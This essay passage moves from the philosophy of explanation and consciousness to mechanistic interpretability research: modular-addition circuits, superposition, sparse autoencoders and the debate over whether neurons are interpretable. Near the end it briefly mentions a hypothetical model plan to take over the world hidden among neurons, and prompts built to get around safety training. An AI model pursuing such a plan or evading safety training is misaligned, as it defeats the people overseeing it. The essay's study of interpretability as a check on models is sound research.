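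Once physicists had shown how moving molecules melt ice and make thermometers rise, they had nothing more to explain about heat. Scientists might similarly show how C-fibres respond to injury and make people pull away. But Levine thought this account would not explain why the firing of C-fibres hurts, or why it feels like anything at all. He concluded only that we don't understand how pain could be physical, not that it is non-physical.

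In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers argued that we can conceive, without contradiction, of a *zombie*, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. He inferred that the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, so science must accept experience as basic, along with new basic laws that connect it with physical processes. Physicists similarly accepted electric charge as basic in the nineteenth century, when they could not explain electricity and magnetism by mechanics. One law Chalmers proposed is that systems organised in the same way, in enough detail, have the same experiences whatever they are made of. He hopes that a few simple laws will cover all sensations, whereas Mill had expected at least one ultimate law for every distinguishable sensation.

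Physicalists, who think that experiences are physical, usually answer that the gap comes from how we think. We can think about a pain by recalling how it feels or by describing what neurons are doing. These ways of thinking are so different that we could not deduce one description from the other, even if both described the same brain state. So we should expect to find zombies conceivable whether or not they are possible.

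Chalmers replies that other identities don't leave a gap of this kind. Someone who knew everything about molecules, and knew what we mean by "heat", could work out that heat is molecular motion, but knowing everything about neurons would not let them work out in the same way what the neurons' firing feels like. Many physicalists accept this difference but deny, as in the reply to Mill, that there are two things for a law to connect.

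The comparison with electric charge is a weak point in Chalmers's case. Charges change how bodies move, so physicists could measure them and test the new laws. Chalmers allows that physics may already account for all our behaviour, in which case his laws would make no difference to anything we do, including what we say about our experiences. They would fail the tests that Newton's gravity passed in 1700, because nobody could detect another person's experiences except through physical signs. But each of us seems to have direct evidence of our own experiences, whereas no chemist had direct evidence of phlogiston. The gap is a good reason to take new primitives seriously, but not yet to accept them.

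### What each obstacle limits

| Obstacle | Does a derivation exist? | Can anyone carry it out? | Would it give understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | Yes, at least in the models | Yes, because coarse-graining removes most of the detail | Only if it shows which details don't matter |
| Undecidability | Not always, for infinite systems | Often not, even for finite systems, because of their size | The theorems leave this open |
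| Wrong methods | Yes | Yes, as the chip's simulator did | Not without finding the adders and other working units |
| Missing primitives | Not from physics alone, if Chalmers is right | Not if none exists | Physicalists think a gap could remain even if experience is physical |

If engineers know all the parts and connections of a finite machine, neither undecidability nor missing primitives would prevent them from deriving what it does. Understanding the machine then depends on finding the right units and showing which of the remaining details people can ignore.

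## A small neural network explained almost completely, and what stays unexplained in it

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read and change every part of it, as with the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. But unlike the chip's adders, which engineers designed, the working units inside a neural network form during training, and researchers have to find them afterwards. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define *mechanistic interpretability* as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They trace the idea to the philosophy of mechanisms that Craver and others developed for biology.

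### How a network computes and how it learns

A neuron in a network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies a rule called ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total unchanged. The neuron's output is called its *activation*. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −2, the total is −0.5, so the activation is 0. If we change the second weight to −1, the total and the activation are both 0.5.

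Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. In a network that chooses among possible answers, the last layer gives each answer a score, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

The weights start as random numbers. Engineers then train the network by *gradient descent*:

1. Run the network on examples whose right answers are known.
2. Calculate the *loss*, which is large when the network gives the right answers a low probability.
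3. For each weight, calculate how quickly the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and start again.

Engineers often add *weight decay*, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

We can work out a neural network's output from its weights and input by arithmetic, whose rules hold because engineers chose them. We need experience only to know that the computer is working properly. This differs from the cases Hume had in mind when he argued that nobody could work out an effect from its cause by reason alone. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can also record every weight and activation throughout training. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything in them is hidden.

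### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained one small network in unusual detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They had trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which leaves 7.

The network is a small transformer, the type used in current language models. It turns each of the two numbers into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer combines information from the two lists and passes it to a layer of 512 neurons. The network then scores all 113 possible answers. It has about 227,000 weights.

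Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 rounds it had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the others. It took about 10,000 rounds to get nearly all of those right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

The network's method is like adding hours on a clock. For a whole number *k*, called the *frequency*, each number *a* lies on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Adding 113 to a number moves it around the circle exactly *k* times, so 120 and 7 are at the same point.

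1. The first layer represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using the identities
cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,
sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the last layer calculates
cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*.

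The last cosine reaches its maximum, 1, only when *c* is the right answer. But some wrong answers give values very close to 1, so the network does the calculation at five frequencies and adds the results. The table shows the results for 100 + 20 if all five frequencies count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network.

| Frequency | *c* = 7 (right) | *c* = 8 | *c* = 15 | *c* = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
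| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14 alone, the network could hardly tell 7 from 15 or 23. With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

### How much this explains

The network produces about 1.44 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five cosines, each with one adjustable multiplier, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in these scores. When they replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the remaining 5 per cent seems to be noise that makes the network slightly worse at adding.

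They also tested the explanation by changing the network. The last layer reads ten patterns in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these patterns halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the loss of 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

Individual neurons fit the explanation less neatly. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation, but the other 79 have no such formula. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Even so, this network is much tidier than a large language model, in which single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

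The explanation therefore accounts almost completely for why the network adds correctly, but less completely for its exact scores.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them seemed to use a different method. The identities in step 2 require multiplying something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. A normal attention layer can do this, but Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was fixed. These averaged the two points on the circle instead. The midpoint is at

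cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc like slices of a pizza.

The pizza method gives answer *c* the score |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The first factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where the slices meet. Using several circles makes up for this. One network got 32.8 per cent of answers right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. For each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

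Zhong and colleagues could make either method more likely by changing the strength of the attention or the width of the network. But only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers. In the table, frequency 14 leaves 7, 15 and 23 as candidates, frequency 35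 rules out 15, and frequency 52 rules out 23.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the inputs to its neurons formed the same disc of midpoints as in a pizza network, and concluded that the clock method, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

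This casts doubt on step 2 of the explanation, which describes how the network combines the two numbers, but not on the formula for the final scores, which Nanda and colleagues tested directly. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between the scores of the two kinds of network also remain. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail we include, just as membranes with different proteins can have the same conductance.

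One experiment shows directly that some details of the activation function don't matter. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network with ReLU to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |*x*| or *x*², but did no better than chance with *x* or *x*³. This makes sense because ReLU(*x*) = ½*x* + ½|*x*|, and in a network with many neurons the ½*x* parts cancel out, leaving only the symmetrical part, ½|*x*|.

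### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Anyone can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 12,769 pairs, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) studied whether understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible. They compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, using 151 networks trained from different random starting points.

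Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave a guarantee closer to the real accuracy. The main difficulty was small errors with no pattern. If nobody can say how these errors combine, a short proof has to allow for the worst case. So they can matter to a proof even if they hardly affect the network's answers.

### Why training finds this method

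An explanation of how the network adds takes its weights as given. Why the weights have those values is a question about training. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, call these the reverse and forward questions. We can answer the first without the second, just as anatomists knew how the heart pumps blood long before anyone knew how hearts evolved.

The mathematics of the task partly answers the second question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows why waves suit addition. If we write a wave as e^(*iwa*), adding *c* to *a* only multiplies the wave by a fixed number, e^(*iwc*). A few waves can therefore replace an addition table with 12,769 entries.

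This also holds for other kinds of network that do addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in networks that read their inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in a network that generates images of the answers.

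*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network had turned multiplication modulo 113 into addition. Multiplication had at first seemed to need a messier method. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, modulo 113, so we can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2 modulo 113. The network's weights look simple once we arrange the numbers by exponent.

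But the mathematics shows only that the wave method would work. A table of memorised answers would fit the training pairs just as well. Wang and colleagues start from the data to explain why training produces waves. While the weights are small, each training step depends mainly on a few statistics, such as how often each answer goes with each pair of numbers. If we fix *a*, the right answer is always *b* shifted by *a*. Waves are the patterns that are only multiplied by a number when shifted, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

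He and colleagues had assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the data, which is a deeper explanation, but they did so for a simple two-layer network, not for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

### Why it does not just memorise

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar. In their main network, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent per round. If nothing in the training data counteracted this, a weight would lose more than 99.99 per cent of its size over 10,000 rounds. The wave method uses the same weights for every pair, so it can fit the data with smaller weights than memorising needs. After the network had memorised the training pairs, the wave method grew gradually for about 8,000 rounds, and then what remained of the memorised answers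 faded.

Wang and colleagues varied the amount of weight decay in networks trained on data with 10 per cent random labels. With no weight decay, the network learned every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and got every new pair wrong. With a little weight decay, it still learned the wrong labels but got almost all new pairs right. With five times as much, it did not learn the wrong labels and still did well on new pairs. When they doubled that amount, training failed.

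Whether the network finds a general solution therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the task and the data.

### Why these five frequencies

Nothing in the task favors frequency 14. Because 113 is prime, we can relabel the numbers so that any frequency becomes any other, without changing the addition. Similarly, the laws of physics do not determine which way Anderson's sugar molecule twists. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts, each used a different set of frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

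He and colleagues explain how a random start could lead to such a result. In their simpler network, each neuron begins as a mixture of all frequencies, which compete as training goes on. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger, and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are better aligned. In the simplest case, where the waves are already aligned and the two layers stay in proportion, a frequency's strength β follows

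dβ/d*t* = 2*p*β²,

where *p* is the modulus. The solution is β = β₀/(1 − 2*p*β₀*t*), where β₀ is the starting strength. If one frequency starts 10 per cent stronger than another, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold. The early leader therefore takes over the neuron.

He and colleagues proved their result for neurons that square their inputs, with very small starting weights and every pair in the training data. Something similar probably happens in the transformer, but nobody has proved it. The transformer was trained on only 30 per cent of the pairs, and that particular selection may also have favoured some frequencies.

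The *number* of frequencies is harder to explain. McCracken and colleagues showed that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. But the simplest networks use every available frequency, while those that have an extra layer or can learn how to represent their inputs use only a few. McCracken and colleagues said they did not know why. This difference is unexplained but very unlikely to be brute, since anyone can rerun the training and look for the cause.

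### Is the random start a brute fact?

The explanation of why the network uses frequency 14 leads back to its starting weights. These are random only in a loose sense, because a computer normally produces them by a fixed procedure from a number called the *seed*, and the same procedure with the same seed gives the same weights. The choice of seed, whether made by a person or a computer, has ordinary causes too. So the starting weights are a relative terminal, where researchers stop because the next answer would not interest them.

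It would not interest them because most other seeds would have led to a network that adds just as well. The seed helps explain why the network uses frequency 14, but not why it uses waves. Even for the choice of frequency, the seed alone explains little. The theory of He and colleagues improves on it by identifying what matters about the starting weights, namely the strength and alignment of each frequency.

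Engineers could take their random numbers from radioactive decay instead. If quantum events have no further cause, the chain would end in a brute fact. But the network would work the same way, and our explanation of how it adds would be no worse. Similarly, the broken window has the same explanation whether or not the brick had a cause.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues predict that researchers will develop a general theory of how networks learn, which they call *learning mechanics*. They give five reasons for optimism:

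- Researchers can solve some simple networks exactly.
- Networks often become easier to describe in a limit, such as infinite width, much as materials do when physicists treat them as infinite.
- Simple laws relate quantities such as a network's size and its error.
- Researchers increasingly understand the effects of training settings, such as the size of each step.
- Very different networks often develop similar behaviour and similar internal representations.

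Work on arithmetic supports the first of these. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which a simple network learns its frequencies, starting with those strongest in its inputs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis of He and colleagues to a wider class of operations that combine two things into a third.

The theory would mainly explain the dynamics of learning, such as why training reaches a general solution and how quickly. Because it would describe averages over many weights, it usually wouldn't explain why one network came to use frequency 14. Simon and colleagues leave the details of particular circuits to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and they compare learning mechanics to physics. They also expect their theory to fail for many small, specially built networks, which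 might include the one that adds modulo 113.

Their prediction is plausible, but most of the exact results so far are for networks much simpler than the ones people use. Simon and colleagues admit that current understanding is "primitive" and that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error.

The training data may be the hardest part to explain. Wang and colleagues could derive waves from the training data because a single rule, addition modulo 113, generates all the correct answers. Nobody has a comparable rule for the text that language models learn from. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions of real data have not yet been described simply. A theory of learning could take the patterns in the text as given and explain how a network learns them. To explain why the patterns are there, we would have to study the people who wrote the text and the world they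 were writing about.

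## Which parts of a neural network should count as basic

Researchers had a mathematical reason to look for waves in the network that adds modulo 113, but they have no comparable guide to what to look for in a language model. They disagree about which units should be the primitives, the ones an explanation starts from. They began with single neurons and moved on to patterns across many neurons, but some have recently gone back to neurons.

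### A neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014 to recognise what is in a photograph. Many of its neurons seemed to have one recognisable job, such as detecting curves. But one neuron in a late layer responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Saying that the network recognised a cat because this neuron was active explains little, since a car could have activated it just as well.

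Language models looked even less promising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a larger model, GPT-2 XL.

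### Three features in two neurons

The most popular explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over neurons that it shares with other features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car.

Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to store three features, A, B and C. We can draw the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart:

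A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

If several features are present, their arrows add up. A neuron in a later layer detects A by using A's coordinates as its weights and applying ReLU. Two more neurons detect B and C in the same way.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
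| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present but get worse when features occur together, so the arrangement works well only for rare features. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) describes two neurons that represent five features. Each feature has its own direction, pointing to one corner of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so the reading for one feature picks up 31 per cent of its neighbour's strength. A large network has much more room, and with 10,000 neurons two random directions typically overlap by about 1 per cent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) shows that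 tiny networks learn arrangements such as triangles and pentagons when features are rare enough.

If language models work this way, single neurons are poor primitives. In the example, an activation of −½ in the first neuron could mean B or C.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two neurons could represent two features as the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

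### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to recover the arrows from its activity. They usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a common version on a family of language models called Pythia:

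1. Run the language model on text and record its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, **x**, for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens. In their largest model, each list has 4,096 numbers.
2. Set up a dictionary of arrows, **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, with many more arrows than **x** has numbers. They used 64 times as many, which makes 262,144 for the largest model.
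3. For each **x**, calculate a strength *f* for every item, keep the 32 largest strengths and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the activity as **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …, where **b** is the same for every token.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the arrows, **b** and the rule for calculating strengths, so that the rebuilt activity gets closer to **x**.
6. For each item, collect the passages in which it is strongest and describe what they have in common. Another language model usually writes the description, which researchers then test on other passages.

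If a dictionary item is strong in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers may call it a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" can then mean either the internal pattern, which philosophers call the *vehicle* of a representation, or the thing represented, which they call its *content*. Dictionary items are candidates for vehicles. In step 6, researchers try to find their contents, and this could go wrong even if step 5 had gone well.

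### Why dictionary items are not atoms

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary, and the size affects which items it contains. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) describes a small dictionary with a single item for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same model had three: one for letters in these strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. When one item divides into several like this, it is called *feature splitting*. Williams and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to decide which size is right.

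*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that even a large dictionary does not reach the smallest pieces. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the arrows in a dictionary, and it rewrote an item for Einstein as a combination of items for scientists, Germany and famous people. So some items in large dictionaries are more specific combinations rather than smaller pieces. But the second autoencoder accounted for only a little over half of the variance in the arrows, so it did not find the smallest pieces either.

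Something can be basic in one theory and still have a deeper explanation. Griffith's theory of fracture treats surface energy as basic, although the bonds between atoms explain it. Similarly, the features in a dictionary learned from a neural network often split into more specific features when a larger dictionary is trained, but this alone is not a strong objection to treating them as basic.

Worse, the items may depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same layer of a language model, using the same data but different random starts, and the dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their items. Astral Codex Ten's review of the field, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), also reports that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed.

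Heap and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could find convincing items in a network that had learned nothing. They replaced all the weights in Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described 100 items from each autoencoder's dictionary, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens would activate the items. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise for each token, the scores fell almost to chance.

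This is probably because the text already has a structure that autoencoders can find. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve this pattern without computing anything useful. However, the items in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So some dictionary items probably reflect what a model has learned, but a good description of an item is not enough to show that it does.

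### Decomposing weights, and curved representations

Even a dictionary that rebuilt the activity perfectly might leave out something the network uses. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals by combining fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some later neurons respond to large things and others only to elephants. Either a dictionary of attributes or a dictionary of animals could rebuild the activity, but the first would have no item for elephants and the second would have none for size. Adding their full reconstructions together would count the activity twice. To tell that the model uses both kinds of feature, we have to look at what later layers do with the activity.

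This is a good reason to decompose the weights, which determine what the layers do. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write a network's weights as a sum of simple components and look for a sum in which the network needs only a few of them to process each input. They tested the method on toy networks for which they knew what the components should be, so it was still unclear whether it would work on large models.

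Some features may also not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which they use to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The network that adds modulo 113 also uses circles. A dictionary can only approximate a circle or other smooth curve with separate items along it, and a larger dictionary can use more of them. In such cases, there would be no true number of items to find.

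### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. In a transformer, a layer of neurons uses a set of weights to mix its activations together, then adds the mixture to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers read. Earlier researchers had compared dictionary items with this mixture, not with the activations themselves.

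The activations have a special status because each neuron applies its rule separately. Suppose the totals in two neurons are 3 and −1. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, and each result depends on one neuron. We could also describe the pair by its sum, 2, and its difference, 4. But the old sum isn't enough to determine the new one, because ReLU changes the sum of 3 and −1 from 2 to 3 but leaves the sum of 1 and 1 at 2. This step is therefore simpler to describe in terms of neurons than in terms of most other directions.

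Arora and colleagues tested the idea on how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, set all but the top contributors to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference was left. Using activations in place of mixtures made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

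With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons, counted once for each token at which they matter, preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing them nearly eliminated it. The neuron circuits were then about as small as circuits made of dictionary items. This is a large reduction from the model's more than 450,000 neurons, although subject-verb agreement is a narrow task. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as finding the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

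Treating neurons as basic also leaves no reconstruction error, because neurons are parts of the original model. A dictionary only approximates the model's activity, so researchers who build circuits from its items need an extra term for the activity it misses.

### The V-shape

Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, argued in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had misunderstood it. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that different objects share.

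Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron extends what it already detects to something related. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, knowing one thing a neuron detects would often help us guess the others. It would hardly help under superposition, where a network puts unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

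To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep networks learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to at least 99 per cent. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a lack of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons detected broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is better evidence than the V-shape, because the two hypotheses predict different results.

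Cammarata counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate *poles*. A preliminary audit suggested that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones, with 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some base64 strings, which, when decoded, contained words with "pr" in them.

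Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent on the same measure. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the tools had also improved, and "one main meaning" may be an easier standard.

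### Testing descriptions of neurons

Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Four colleagues joined him in a more systematic study the following month. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that people can understand neural networks, so its tests of the claim deserve a close look.

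In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the job they do. Most neurons had one job, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons.

| Test | Result |
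|---|---|
| Remove the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model runs | The loss rises by 2.9 per cent |
| Use a description to judge whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95 per cent accuracy, when the alternatives are random texts |
| Switch a neuron off, then put back activations predicted from its description | Repairs 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, where the neuron fires strongly |
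| Use a description to write text that makes a neuron fire | The neuron fires more strongly than anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The first result means that most of what matters on a given input depends on relatively few activations. It does not mean that 92.2 per cent of the neurons are useless, since a neuron that is weak on one input may be strong on another.

The 95 per cent figure is also easy to misread. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and that the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not it fires. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would pick about 51, and the neuron would fire in only one of them. So a description can score well on this test and still be too broad to predict when the neuron fires in ordinary use.

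The test of switching neurons off is more convincing because it measures effects on the model. A description that only sounded plausible would not help to repair the damage. This partly answers the worry raised by Heap and colleagues, since a random network has no ability that could be damaged or repaired. But the test covers only strong activations, and the descriptions work less well for weak ones.

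Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

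Some evidence counts against treating neurons as basic. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, neurons were a worse starting point for explanation than *principal components*, the directions along which the activity varies most. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet lacks the later improvements that made InceptionV1 easier to interpret. If so, whether neurons are good primitives depends on how engineers built the network.

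### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the modular addition study, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

An ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a description such as "V-shapes" is useful only if it also lets us predict what will not activate the neuron. This one does fairly well, since the neuron responds to pool tables and fox faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V. Cammarata thereby concedes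 part of Nanda's point. Cammarata also accepts that the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing", but thinks it matters more *why* a neuron responds to several things.

Nanda also objects that even if we can make sense of some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that might combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata hopes each neuron researchers understand will limit what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Tigges and colleagues also studied neurons through their connections, and Arora and colleagues found whole circuits, but these are still small parts of a model.

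In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts Goodfire used. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, or on prompts designed to get around its safety training. We most need explanations for unusual inputs like these, so asking for further tests seems fair.

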